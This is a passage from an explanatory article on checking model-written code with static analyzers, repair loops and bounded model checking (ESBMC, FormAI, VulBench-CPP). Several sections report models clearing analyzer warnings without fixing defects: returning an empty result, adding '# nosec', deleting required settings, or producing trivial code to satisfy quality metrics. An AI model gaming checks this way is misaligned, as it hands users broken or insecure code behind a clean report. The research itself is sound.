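Suppose the loop also has a counter `j`, which starts at 0 and increases by one along with `i`, and the code writes to `a[j]` instead of `a[i]`. The program is still safe because `j` always equals `i`. But widening raises the upper limit of `j` to max, and no test on `j` brings it back down. The analyzer therefore raises false alarms that `a[j]` may be out of bounds and that `j + 1` may overflow.

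Intervals cannot express that two variables are equal, so a relational analysis tracks linear relationships between variables instead. It often uses polyhedra, which describe sets of values with linear inequalities. Such an analysis can establish that `i - j` is 0, and therefore that `j`, like `i`, is at most 99. This takes more time and memory, particularly with many variables. Alternatively, the analyzer can follow the 100 iterations one at a time without widening, which works here because the number of iterations is small and known.

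A developer can also supply missing facts. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, a report by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues on an October 2025 seminar, discusses an alarm about a possible overflow in `a + b`, where the overly wide intervals come from function parameters and from widening. If the tool showed where these intervals came from, the developer could state the parameters' real ranges as a precondition and rerun the analysis. It is harder to say what the developer should do if the alarm comes from the widening itself.

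### Sound analyzers and where people have used them

Eva, a Frama-C plugin that analyzes C programs, reports the values that variables can take and alarms for problems such as out-of-bounds indices, divisions by zero and overflows. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) describes giving these reports to a language model, which used the alarms to write preconditions that rule out the errors.

Astrée is a commercial analyzer for safety-critical C and C++. Its maker, AbsInt, says in *Fast and sound static analysis* that Airbus has used Astrée since 2003 on software for aircraft including the A380. AbsInt also says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée met the institute's criteria for sound analysis.

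Mopsa is an open-source research platform that analyzes C and Python. *Try-Mopsa* (2025) explains that it includes intervals and polyhedra, and that users choose which to combine through a configuration file. According to *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024), Mopsa won the Software-Systems track of a software verification competition in 2024.

There seems to be no sizeable published study that runs any of these tools on model-written code. MathWorks advertises a similar analyzer, *Polyspace Code Prover*, for code from AI assistants, but the advertising gives no failure rates. Dolcetti and colleagues ran Meta's Infer on C programs that models had written for 100 short exercises. Infer classified 87–96% of each model's programs as safe, though only 46–65% passed their tests. Infer can miss errors as well as report false ones, so its classification doesn't prove that a program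 is safe.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) shows some of the practical difficulties, although it concerns model-written annotations rather than model-written programs. Eva successfully analyzed only 145 of 355 C files, and those 145 averaged 0.29 alarms each. The paper also gives an average of 0.12 across all 355 files, but this counts the 210 failed analyses as having no alarms.

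Such failures may partly explain why the study is missing. A sound analyzer needs a starting point, a description of the inputs, and either the source or a model of every library function the code calls. Benchmarks for language models mostly consist of short functions that come with none of this, and many are in Python, which Eva and Astrée do not analyze.

### Choosing between heuristic and sound analyzers

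Heuristic tools are fast enough to run on every change, accept incomplete programs and cover many languages. They can also report weaknesses that cause no run-time error, such as storing passwords with a weak hash, which an analyzer that looks only for overflows and bad memory accesses would miss. Heuristic tools can limit false alarms by reporting only likely problems, though their success varies. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, CodeQL flagged about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep about 31%.

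The case for sound analyzers is that a clean result from a heuristic tool is weak evidence. About 32% of the programs that CodeQL did not flag were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all programs, so a clean result alone should have made a reviewer only slightly more confident. If Eva, a sound analyzer, raises no overflow alarm, no overflow can occur under the stated assumptions. According to Ferrara and colleagues, this guarantee has made sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, but much of industry still relies on shallower checks.

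The main obstacle is the work of setting up the analysis and reviewing its alarms, and language models may be able to do some of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) starts with a bug finder's warnings about the Linux kernel. For each warning, a model writes a harness containing the relevant code, and Eva determines whether the error can occur in it. A separate check looks for harnesses that exclude the executions the warning is about. When the researchers let the model make the final decision instead of Eva, the system began to dismiss real bugs.

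This extra work is probably worthwhile for C code that a team wants to merge without reading closely. For a large Python web application, a heuristic analyzer is usually the only practical choice, and someone should still read the code it does not flag.

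## Analyzer warnings as a repair signal

An analyzer's warnings can go back to the model that wrote the code, with a request to fix them, instead of to a reviewer. This saves the reviewer's time but makes false alarms more harmful. Developers tend to ignore warnings they think are false, but *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found that models tend to change the code anyway and sometimes break it.

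### The repair loop

The basic loop works like the compile-and-retry method for type errors, with an analyzer in place of the compiler. It stops when the analyzer reports no warnings or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the task is to read a program's settings from YAML, a common text format for configuration files, and the model writes this:

```python
def read_settings(text):
    return yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
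```

Bandit, an analyzer for Python, warns that this call can create arbitrary Python objects. An attacker who controls `text` could use it to run commands on the machine. The fix is a small substitution:

```python
def read_settings(text):
    return yaml.safe_load(text)
```

`safe_load` creates only plain data such as numbers, strings and lists, so the function still reads ordinary settings. But the following version also ends the loop:

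```python
def read_settings(text):
    return {}
```

A model could clear a Bandit warning about an unsafe `yaml.load` call by replacing it with `safe_load`. It could also delete the call, which leaves the function unable to do its job, or keep the original line and add the comment `# nosec`, which makes Bandit skip it. Bandit reports nothing for any of these three versions, although only `safe_load` fixes the defect and keeps the function useful.

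### Warnings during generation

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tests Steering, a method that gives the model warnings while it is still writing. A script runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the script deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue from there. If the same alert comes back, the model starts writing the program over. The script intervenes at most five times per program.

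The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Security tests, live attacks or a language model judge determined whether the final programs were secure, so the evaluation did not rely on the analyzers whose warnings had guided the repairs.

Steering worked best with DeepSeek on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks selected because an analyzer had flagged a model's solution to each one. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share that were secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. These figures are approximate because a language model judged both security and function. When two experts labelled 50 of the programs for security, they agreed on only 66%.

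Much of this gain doesn't require an analyzer. When DeepSeek criticized and revised its own code, 63.5% of the programs were working and secure. That used 18.3 times as many output tokens as ordinary generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any of the methods.

The researchers also classified what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted a program. The table covers all three of their benchmarks.

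| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program now works and is secure | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| Working program broken | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Alert gone, program works but is still insecure | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Alert remains, or program was already secure | 62% | 64% | 57% |
| Program was already broken | 3% | 9% | 11% |

The third row is an upper limit on how often the model silenced a warning without fixing the defect, because some of those programs may contain an unrelated weakness.

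Results depended heavily on the kind of fix. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a local change, and for two of the three models it helped more often than it hurt. Removing `eval`, which runs text as Python code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 such cases and broke no programs, whereas Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

Some warnings contradict the task. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, the specification requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models not to follow recommendations that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because nobody could reach the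 servers. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

The researchers therefore recommend removing warnings that conflict with the specification and passing the model only those with a simple, local fix. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which warnings qualify, and this brings back some of the review work the loop was meant to save.

### Raw and explained feedback

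Analyzer messages are often terse. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation helps in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025). In one condition, the model received the line number and CodeQL's message, for example that a user-controlled path might give an attacker access to unexpected files. In the other, GPT-4o first explained why the code was vulnerable and suggested a remedy, such as allowing only files in a particular folder.

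The experiments covered eight models, all now old, and three sets of Python tasks. Raw analyzer feedback reduced vulnerabilities for every model. Adding explanations helped further on two of the sets, mostly with models that were better at following instructions, but gave no consistent advantage on the set drawn from real projects, where a program often triggers several warnings. GPT-4o benefited most from feedback. Its rate of targeted vulnerabilities fell by 7.3, 15.7 and 8.7 percentage points on the three sets.

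However, CodeQL both supplied the feedback and scored the repaired programs, and the study measured security but not whether the code worked. A repair that deleted the vulnerable feature would have counted as a success. The results show that explanations help models satisfy CodeQL, but not how many repairs removed the vulnerability and kept the code working.

### When the analyzer is the only judge

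With DeepSeek and Steering on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and drew no warnings from Semgrep or Bandit rose by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12. Across four analyzer-guided methods and three models, the gain was significant in all 12 comparisons when the analyzers judged the programs, but in only two when the language model did.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They applied three methods to Python tasks with tests for both function and security.

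| Method | CodeQL finds nothing | Passes the tests | Ratio | Doesn't run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 21.6 | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 7.4 | 60.0% |

The claims that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times and that 37–60% of "secure" outputs are non-functional come from these numbers. The 7-to-21-times ratios compare different things, since CodeQL checks only for weaknesses, while the tests also require the program to work. The 37–60% figures are percentages of all the programs each method should have produced, not just those CodeQL passed. This makes little difference for PromSec, because CodeQL passed nearly all of them.

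PromSec is also the only one of the three that uses an analyzer loop. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model instead. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, repairs it with a separate neural network, and turns the result into a better prompt. It repeats these steps until Bandit finds no issues or the loop reaches a limit. One task asked for a function that reads data from a web request's form. PromSec's version treated the request as a dictionary and crashed, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. For another task, PromSec produced code that generates a secure key, but as a script instead of the required function. That failure would be easy to correct, so the 60% includes some programs that are close to usable.

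The exact success rates are uncertain. Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter measure that requires a program to pass the tests and satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. PromSec scores 15.5% on this measure but only 13.3% on the tests alone, which is impossible if both figures describe the same programs. Both figures are far below 98.5%.

Other studies also found that PromSec often breaks code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports that PromSec removed the insecure code in 58 of 63 cases examined, and that secure-generation methods, including PromSec, broke working programs. In the RiskyPy experiment, PromSec reduced the share of working Qwen2.5-Coder-14B programs from 72.6% to 1.4%, although the researchers had to retrain PromSec's neural network.

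These PromSec results come from older models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code, then reran ten methods on four models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5. In the reviewed studies, analyzer loops preserved correctness mainly when they also rejected versions that failed tests. Some methods also learned to exploit an automated quality measure, for example by producing trivial code.

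Kadam's own experiment gave every method the same number of model calls. The baseline used its calls to write several independent programs and kept the one with the best score, which was based largely on analyzer results. The analyzer loop beat this baseline only on the number of issues its analyzers reported, and a language model judging code quality rated the loop's code lower for all four models. An analyzer may therefore be at least as useful for choosing among drafts as for repairing one.

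### Returning a counterexample

A bounded model checker gives the language model more information for a repair than a warning does, because its counterexample includes failing values and the path to the error. It also accepts a new version only if it finds no failing execution within its bound, whereas a pattern-based warning disappears as soon as the code no longer matches the pattern.

Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, in *A New Era in Software Security*, built ESBMC-AI, which sends counterexamples from the model checker ESBMC to GPT-4o. Each prompt combines the code and the counterexample in a template that experts wrote for that type of defect. ESBMC then checks the revised code. In one example, a program stores a number of about 208 billion in an `int`, which is too small to hold it. When asked about the code, GPT-3.5 answered that the number would fit. Given ESBMC's report, a model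 changed the variables to the larger type `long long`, which removed the overflow and kept the calculation.

The study used 50,000 C programs from FormAI, a collection of model-written code, and ESBMC found violations in 31,801 of them. But the published repair rates come from a sample of 1,337 programs after a single repair attempt. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Defect | Programs | ESBMC accepted the repair |
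|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 96% |
| Buffer overflow in `fscanf` | 241 | 91% |
| Buffer overflow in `scanf` | 175 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 86% |
| Null-pointer dereference | 229 | 80% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 71% |
| "Forgotten memory" (leaks and related errors) | 187 | 49% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 41% |

Lower-bound errors are easy to repair because most come from reading empty or failed input, and adding an `if` is enough. For upper-bound errors, the model often only raised the bound by one. In one program, ESBMC reported that an index had to stay below 80, and after the attempted repair it reported the same error with 81. Addition overflows often needed a second round of repair, because fixing the addition could expose an overflow in the multiplication that followed. The second round raised the repair rate for addition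 overflows to 88%.

Tihanyi and colleagues say that models fix only about 31–37% of issues without the counterexample and 80–90% with it. They do not explain which defects the 80–90% range covers, and it leaves out the hardest types in their own table. The counterexample probably helps a great deal, but the size of the benefit is unclear. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

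At least three experts reviewed every patch to check whether it preserved the program's behavior. They found that all 160 `scanf` repairs that ESBMC accepted did. This is better evidence than most analyzer studies offer, although it relies on people reading the code rather than on a test suite.

ESBMC checked each repaired program for up to ten seconds with an unwinding bound of one, and did not check whether loops could run longer. An accepted repair could therefore still contain a failure that needs several iterations to appear.

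A counterexample doesn't prevent false fixes either:

```c
int *make_ramp(int n) { return NULL; }
```

This version satisfies every default safety property. It even satisfies the contract and harness given earlier for `make_ramp`, since both allow a null result.

### Checks outside the loop

A loop that revises code until the analyzer reports no warnings will often end in a clean report whether or not the code is secure. If the analyzer is heuristic, the clean report shows only that the final version no longer triggers its rules. That report is probably weaker evidence than a clean report on a first draft, because the loop rejects every version the analyzer flags and keeps the first one it doesn't. If the analyzer is sound, its guarantee holds regardless of how many attempts the loop makes.

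A second analyzer helps only if it checks for different weaknesses. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for many common weaknesses, and on RiskyPy, a program that stopped triggering one usually stopped triggering the other.

Tests are a more independent check, particularly if the loop has not already used them. Kadam's analyzer loop rejected versions that failed a set of public tests, but it still lowered the two strongest models' scores by up to 9.94 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. It caused no measurable loss on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the damage may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training.

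Two tests would be enough to tell the three versions of `read_settings` apart. The first passes `port: 80` and checks that the number 80 comes back. The version that returns an empty dictionary fails this test. The second passes text that tries to run a command and checks that nothing runs. The `# nosec` version fails this one. The version with `safe_load` passes both.

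## Bounded model checking of the FormAI programs

ESBMC, the tool whose counterexamples guided GPT-4o's repairs, is a bounded model checker. It tracks exact values, whereas an interval analysis tracks ranges, but it usually covers only a limited number of loop iterations. Researchers also used it to estimate how often model-written C is unsafe by running it on two large collections of generated programs, FormAI (2023) and FormAI-v2 (2024). ESBMC classified more than half of the programs in each collection as "vulnerable".

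### From a loop to a formula

This loop writes `n` entries into an array of four:

```c
int a[4];
int n = any_int();
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = i;
```

The checker first unrolls the loop, which means replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. With an unwinding bound of two, the loop becomes:

```c
int i = 0;
if (i < n) {
    a[i] = i; i = i + 1;
    if (i < n) {
        a[i] = i; i = i + 1;
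    }
}
```

Variables in a formula can't change, so the checker gives each assignment a fresh variable, as in i₁ = 0, i₂ = i₁ + 1 and i₃ = i₂ + 1. Where two branches meet, it adds a variable whose value depends on which branch ran. If one branch sets `x` to 1 and the other sets it to 5, the formula allows only those two values, which avoids the false alarm that interval analysis raised about dividing by `x - 3`.

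The formula also has to match the machine's arithmetic. An `int` becomes a 32-bit bit-vector, and bit-vector arithmetic wraps around. To detect overflow, the checker therefore needs a separate condition for each signed operation. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (Kleine Büning, Balyo and Sinz, 2018) defines overflow for 32-bit numbers as a result above 2³¹ − 1 or below −2³¹. Division can also overflow, because −2³¹ divided by −1 is one more than the largest `int`.

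Memory is harder to model, and Kleine Büning and colleagues leave it out of their checker, which could catch the overflow in `make_ramp` but not the write past the end of the block. ESBMC includes memory. It uses the SMT solver's built-in theories of bit-vectors and arrays (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, *ESBMC*, 2026). In the theory of arrays, each write creates a new array that equals the old one except at a single index. For pointers, a checker also has to track object sizes, as SeaBMC does.

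Finally, the checker adds the negation of the property, here that every write to `a[i]` is in bounds. With four copies of the loop body, it asks the solver for an `n` that satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- 0 < n and 0 ≥ 4
- 1 < n and 1 ≥ 4
- 2 < n and 2 ≥ 4
- 3 < n and 3 ≥ 4

The left half of each condition means the loop reaches that write, and the right half means the index is outside the array. No `n` satisfies any of them, so the checker finds no violation within four iterations. A fifth copy adds "4 < n and 4 ≥ 4", which `n` = 5 satisfies, so the solver can return this value as a counterexample.

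Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, give the general formula:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Each state s consists of the current position in the program and the values of all variables. I describes the possible starting states, T holds between two states if the program can step from one to the other, and φ is the property. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some execution of at most k states breaks the property.

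### When the bound is too small

With a bound of four, the array program passes even though it is faulty. An unwinding assertion, placed after the last copy of the loop body, reveals the problem by checking that the loop has finished. Here it checks that `4 < n` is false, which fails for `n = 5`. This failure shows only that the bound is too small, so the next step is to raise the bound or restrict the inputs. If the code first rejected every `n` above 4, the assertion would hold and the clean result would cover all executions.

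Covering all executions can take a lot of computation. Proving a corrected `make_ramp` safe for `n` up to 1000 this way takes a thousand copies of the loop body, but finding a defect often takes far fewer. A bound of one is enough to find all three defects in the original `make_ramp`. The overflow happens before the loop, and the null-pointer write happens in the first iteration. When `n` is 0, that iteration also writes past the end of an empty block.

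People often choose these bounds themselves. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found that 54% of the checks set loop bounds. They note that too small a bound can exclude executions that contain real defects.

### k-induction

No bound is large enough for a loop that can run forever, as the main loop of a server does. This one writes alternately to two entries of the four-element array:

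```c
int i = 0, j = 3;
while (any_int()) {
    a[i] = 0;
    int t = i; i = j; j = t;
}
```

Every write goes to `a[0]` or `a[3]`, so the loop is safe. But checking 1000 iterations doesn't cover the 1001st, and the unwinding assertion fails at every bound.

k-induction can prove that such a loop is safe for any number of iterations. It consists of two checks:

- The base case is ordinary bounded model checking, and shows that the first k iterations are safe.
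- The inductive step lets the variables start with any values at all, assumes that k iterations in a row are safe, and asks whether the next one can fail.

If neither check finds a violation, no iteration can be the first to fail, so none ever fails.

With k = 1, the inductive step fails. The solver can choose `i` = 0 and `j` = 9, which makes one write safe and the next one out of bounds. The inductive step allows these values even though the real program never reaches them. With k = 2, the assumption covers a write to `a[i]` and then one to `a[j]`, so both indices must be in bounds. The third write uses the first index again, so it is also safe. The base case shows that the writes to `a[0]` and `a[3]` are in bounds, which completes the proof.

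Raising k does not always help. In the earlier 100-element loop that counted with `i` but wrote to `a[j]`, the solver can start from `i` = 0 and `j` = 50 and make fifty safe writes before one fails. The inductive step succeeds only once k exceeds 100, and by then the base case has already covered the whole loop. With the added invariant that `i` and `j` are equal, k = 1 is enough.

ESBMC combines the two methods, raising k until it finds a counterexample, proves the property or runs out of time. In their comparison, Dantas and colleagues list only two other checkers that support k-induction, and CBMC, a widely used checker for C, is not one of them.

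### FormAI in 2023

Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 C programs. Each prompt combined one of 200 subjects, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". Each prompt also included instructions to write at least 50 lines and be creative, but did not mention security. The programs averaged 79 lines, and the collection includes only those that compiled. Generating them took a day and cost about $200.

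ESBMC then checked each program for up to 30 seconds with an unwinding bound of one. It completed this process for 106,139 programs and found violations in 57,389. That is 54% of the programs checked, or 51.24% of the whole collection, which is the figure in the paper's comparison of datasets. The paper gives only a combined total for programs that passed and those that received no verdict. Programs that passed are labeled "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k", where the bound is one loop iteration.

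ESBMC reported 197,800 violations. About 45% were buffer overflows in `scanf` and `fscanf`, which read formatted input. Null pointers accounted for 16% and arithmetic overflows for 12%.

### FormAI-v2 in 2024

In the follow-up, *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) used the same prompt with nine models. They collected 331,000 programs and kept 310,531 after removing near-duplicates.

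They chose the new ESBMC settings by trying many combinations on a random sample of 1,000 programs. The table shows five of these combinations. The programs missing from each row ended in an error.

| Method | Time limit | Violation found | Passed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 1 second | 323 | 487 | 177 |
| 10 iterations | 1 second | 79 | 224 | 684 |
| 1 iteration | 1,000 seconds | 428 | 538 | 21 |
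| 3 iterations | 1,000 seconds | 390 | 495 | 94 |
| k-induction | 300 seconds | 491 | 471 | 25 |

The checker can find fewer defects with a larger bound because it runs out of time on the larger formula. It flagged 428 programs with a single iteration, compared with 491 with k-induction, so most of the faulty programs had at least one defect that appears early.

For the full collection, the researchers used k-induction with a limit of 500 seconds per program and added a check for memory leaks. There were four possible verdicts:

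- ESBMC found a violation in 62.07% of the programs.
- It verified 8.27%, meaning that it completed the analysis and found no violation.
- It timed out on 26.99%.
- It failed with an error on 2.67%, for example because it could not parse the code.

The 8.27% is hard to reconcile with the 1,000-program sample, in which ESBMC, with the same settings, found no violation in 416 programs, or 42%. A gap that large between a random sample and the full collection can't be due to chance, and the paper does not mention it. Running 192 checks at once may have caused more timeouts in the full run, but that would not explain why the share of programs with violations also rose, from 52% to 62%.

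Null pointers were the most common of the 765,366 violations, at 38%, followed by buffer overflows in `scanf` at 28%. The mix varied by model, with null pointers making up 60.5% of the violations in programs from Gemma-7B but only 22% in those from GPT-4o-mini, where `scanf` overflows were the most common.

All nine models had violations in more than half of their programs. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out timeouts and errors.

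| Model | Violation found | Verified | Timed out | Violation rate among decided programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 87% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 88% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 93% |
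| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 77% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 81% |

GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest violation rate when all programs are counted but the highest when only decided ones are, because ESBMC timed out on so many of its programs. It also has the fewest violations per line of code among the eight models for which the paper reports that measure. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, which seems right. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about the code that current models write.

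### How to read the counts

The rates depend on how thorough the check is. Both studies used GPT-3.5 with the same prompt, and ESBMC found violations in 54% of the model's checked programs in 2023 and 65% in 2024. The new checker settings probably account for most of the increase, although the 2024 collection also excludes programs shorter than 50 lines.

ESBMC assumes that a program's input can take any value. If a program reads two integers and adds them, ESBMC reports an overflow because someone could enter 2,147,483,647 and 1. In a classroom exercise, the overflow would probably just display a wrong sum, but in a server that computes a buffer size from untrusted input, it could let an attacker corrupt memory. These studies call a program "vulnerable" if some input breaks a safety property that ESBMC checked in its model of the program, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

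The counts also combine many properties, and a program is labelled vulnerable if it violates any one of them. Flagged programs in the second study averaged 3.97 violations each, but these may not be separate mistakes, since one missing null check after `malloc` can make several later uses of the pointer unsafe.

Most of the programs are toys. Each is complete in a single file, many read from the keyboard, and nobody reviewed them or had to fit them into an existing project. Neither study ran ESBMC on human-written programs for the same tasks, so readers cannot tell from the counts whether C written by models is less safe than C written by people.

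Tihanyi and colleagues describe 62% as a minimum because some of the programs that timed out may also contain violations. It is a minimum only if the reported violations are real. The 2023 paper claims "100%" certainty that they are because ESBMC supplies a counterexample for each one, but the checker and its model of the program can both be wrong. While working on the two collections, the researchers found seven bugs in ESBMC and then seventeen, including flaws in its k-induction.

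The `scanf` category is also doubtful. In the 2024 paper's opening example, GPT-4 writes a program that adds two numbers, and ESBMC reports an overflow in the addition and a buffer overflow at each of the two `scanf` calls. When asked for a secure version, GPT-4 reads each number with a call such as `scanf("%d", &number1)` and checks that the input was a number. The paper counts all three problems as unresolved. The addition can still overflow, but `%d` stores exactly one `int`, so no input can make it write past the end of the variable. The C standard leaves the behaviour undefined if the number is too large for an `int`, but that is a different defect. A real buffer overflow can occur when `scanf` reads text with `%s` and no length limit. The published tables put all `scanf` reports in one category, so they do not show how many are real overflows or how many programs would pass without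 the false ones.

The same example includes a version with an explicit overflow test, which the paper presents as a failed fix. The test shown in the paper is correct and would prevent the overflow if it ran before the addition.

### Violations inside the library models

There seem to be no comparable studies of the strongest 2026 models. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, ran ESBMC on recent code, but it came from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, chosen because they run on a laptop. The models wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents, once with an ordinary prompt and once with one asking for secure code.

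ESBMC checked only code from sections that compiled and contained no placeholder functions. At first, 6% of the model outputs met these conditions, rising to 12% after two rounds of repair using compiler errors. ESBMC checked each function separately, with unconstrained arguments, an unwinding bound of eight and a limit of 30 seconds. The researchers then recorded whether each violation came from the generated code or from ESBMC's model of the C++ standard library.

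| Verdict per function | First version | After two rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Verified within the bound | 89 (30%) | 182 (30%) |
| Violation in the generated code | 27 (9%) | 45 (7%) |
| Violation inside a library model | 96 (33%) | 179 (30%) |
| Timed out | 6 (2%) | 43 (7%) |
| Unsupported | 75 (26%) | 152 (25%) |
| Total | 293 | 601 |

ESBMC uses simplified stand-ins for standard library types such as `std::string` and `std::map` instead of analysing the real library. These stand-ins contained 78% of the violations in the first versions and 80% after repair. Most were reports of misaligned or invalid pointers. Counting every violation would have classified 42% of the first functions as vulnerable, but only 9% had a violation in code that the language model wrote.

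The location of a reported violation does not by itself show which code is at fault. C programs that call `gets` are unsafe because the function reads a line of input with no length limit, but in the 2023 FormAI study, ESBMC reported these violations in its own file `io.c`. Tihanyi and colleagues left those reports out because the location would mislead anyone training a model on the labels. In the C++ study, some violations inside the library models may likewise result from bad calls in the generated code, or they may be errors in the library models.

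Mahmud and colleagues did not inspect the violations individually, and call them leads rather than confirmed defects. Even the 27 violations in the generated code may occur only with arguments that no caller would pass. Of the first-version functions ESBMC reported, anywhere from almost none to 42% could therefore have a real defect. The secure prompt made no clear difference. With it, 10 of 138 functions had violations in the generated code, compared with 17 of 155 with the ordinary prompt.

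Gaps in the library models also explain most of the unsupported functions. In a sample of 60, ESBMC failed on 40 because it could not match a call to `insert`, `find` or `substr`, three common string operations. FormAI-v2 largely avoided this problem by using plain C, and only 2.67% of its programs ended in an error.

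## Four kinds of check on the same C++ programs

The FormAI studies used a single tool and had no human-written programs for comparison. Mahmud and colleagues addressed both gaps in *The Illusion of Safety*, a separate study from *Décalage*. Their collection, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest problems. Three language models wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695.

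### The programs and the checks

The problems come from CodeContests, a public dataset from 2021 that includes solutions people submitted to contests. Mahmud and colleagues took up to two accepted human solutions per problem. They also generated three programs per problem with each of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, using a prompt that asked for a complete, efficient program and did not mention security.

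They applied four kinds of check:

- Functional tests run each compiled program on the contest's public test inputs and compare its output with the expected answer. 291 of the problems had no such inputs.
- Cppcheck and clang-tidy are heuristic static analyzers for C++.
- Sanitizers are checks that the compiler inserts into a program to report errors as it runs. AddressSanitizer (ASan) reports bad memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports other undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow. Both ran on the same inputs as the tests.
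- ESBMC checked each program for up to 60 seconds with an unwinding bound of ten. Unwinding assertions were off, so ESBMC could report success even if a loop ran longer than that.

A sanitizer report is better evidence of a defect than an analyzer's warning, because the error happened during a real run. But sanitizers can only detect errors on inputs that someone has tried.

### Which code looks safer

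The table shows the share of programs each tool flagged. The sanitizer column covers programs that compiled, and the ESBMC column covers programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict.

| Author | Programs | Cppcheck | Clang-tidy | Sanitizers | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,238 | 45.6% | 27.7% | 8.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,496 | 33.7% | 33.6% | 9.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2,489 | 36.5% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 64.7% |
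| Human | 1,695 | 45.1% | 59.2% | 2.6% | 60.1% |

Sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human-written ones. Both figures are low partly because about 40% of the compiled programs had no test inputs, so the sanitizers could not flag them. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%. Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across its three sets of programs, so random sampling does not explain the gap.

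Programs for the same problem are not independent, since a hard problem can cause errors in all of them. Mahmud and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that groups programs by problem and adjusts for the share of tests each program passed. The odds of a violation (flagged programs divided by unflagged ones) were 2.15 times as high for model code, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.52 to 3.03. The unadjusted ratio, calculated from the paper's counts, is about 4.

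Even the adjusted comparison probably favours the human code, because the contests had already accepted every human solution, whereas the models' programs were first attempts. This matters most for signed overflow, which usually produces a wrong answer and so gets a submission rejected. Sanitizers found it in 5.05% of compiled model programs and 0.66% of human ones. Heap buffer overflows were about ten times as common in model code. Out-of-bounds reads, which may not change the answer, were more common in human code.

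Adjusting for test results can't fully correct for this, because the tests measured correctness imprecisely. Only 75% of the human solutions passed every public test, although the contests had accepted them all. This may be because some problems have several right answers and the tests accepted only one.

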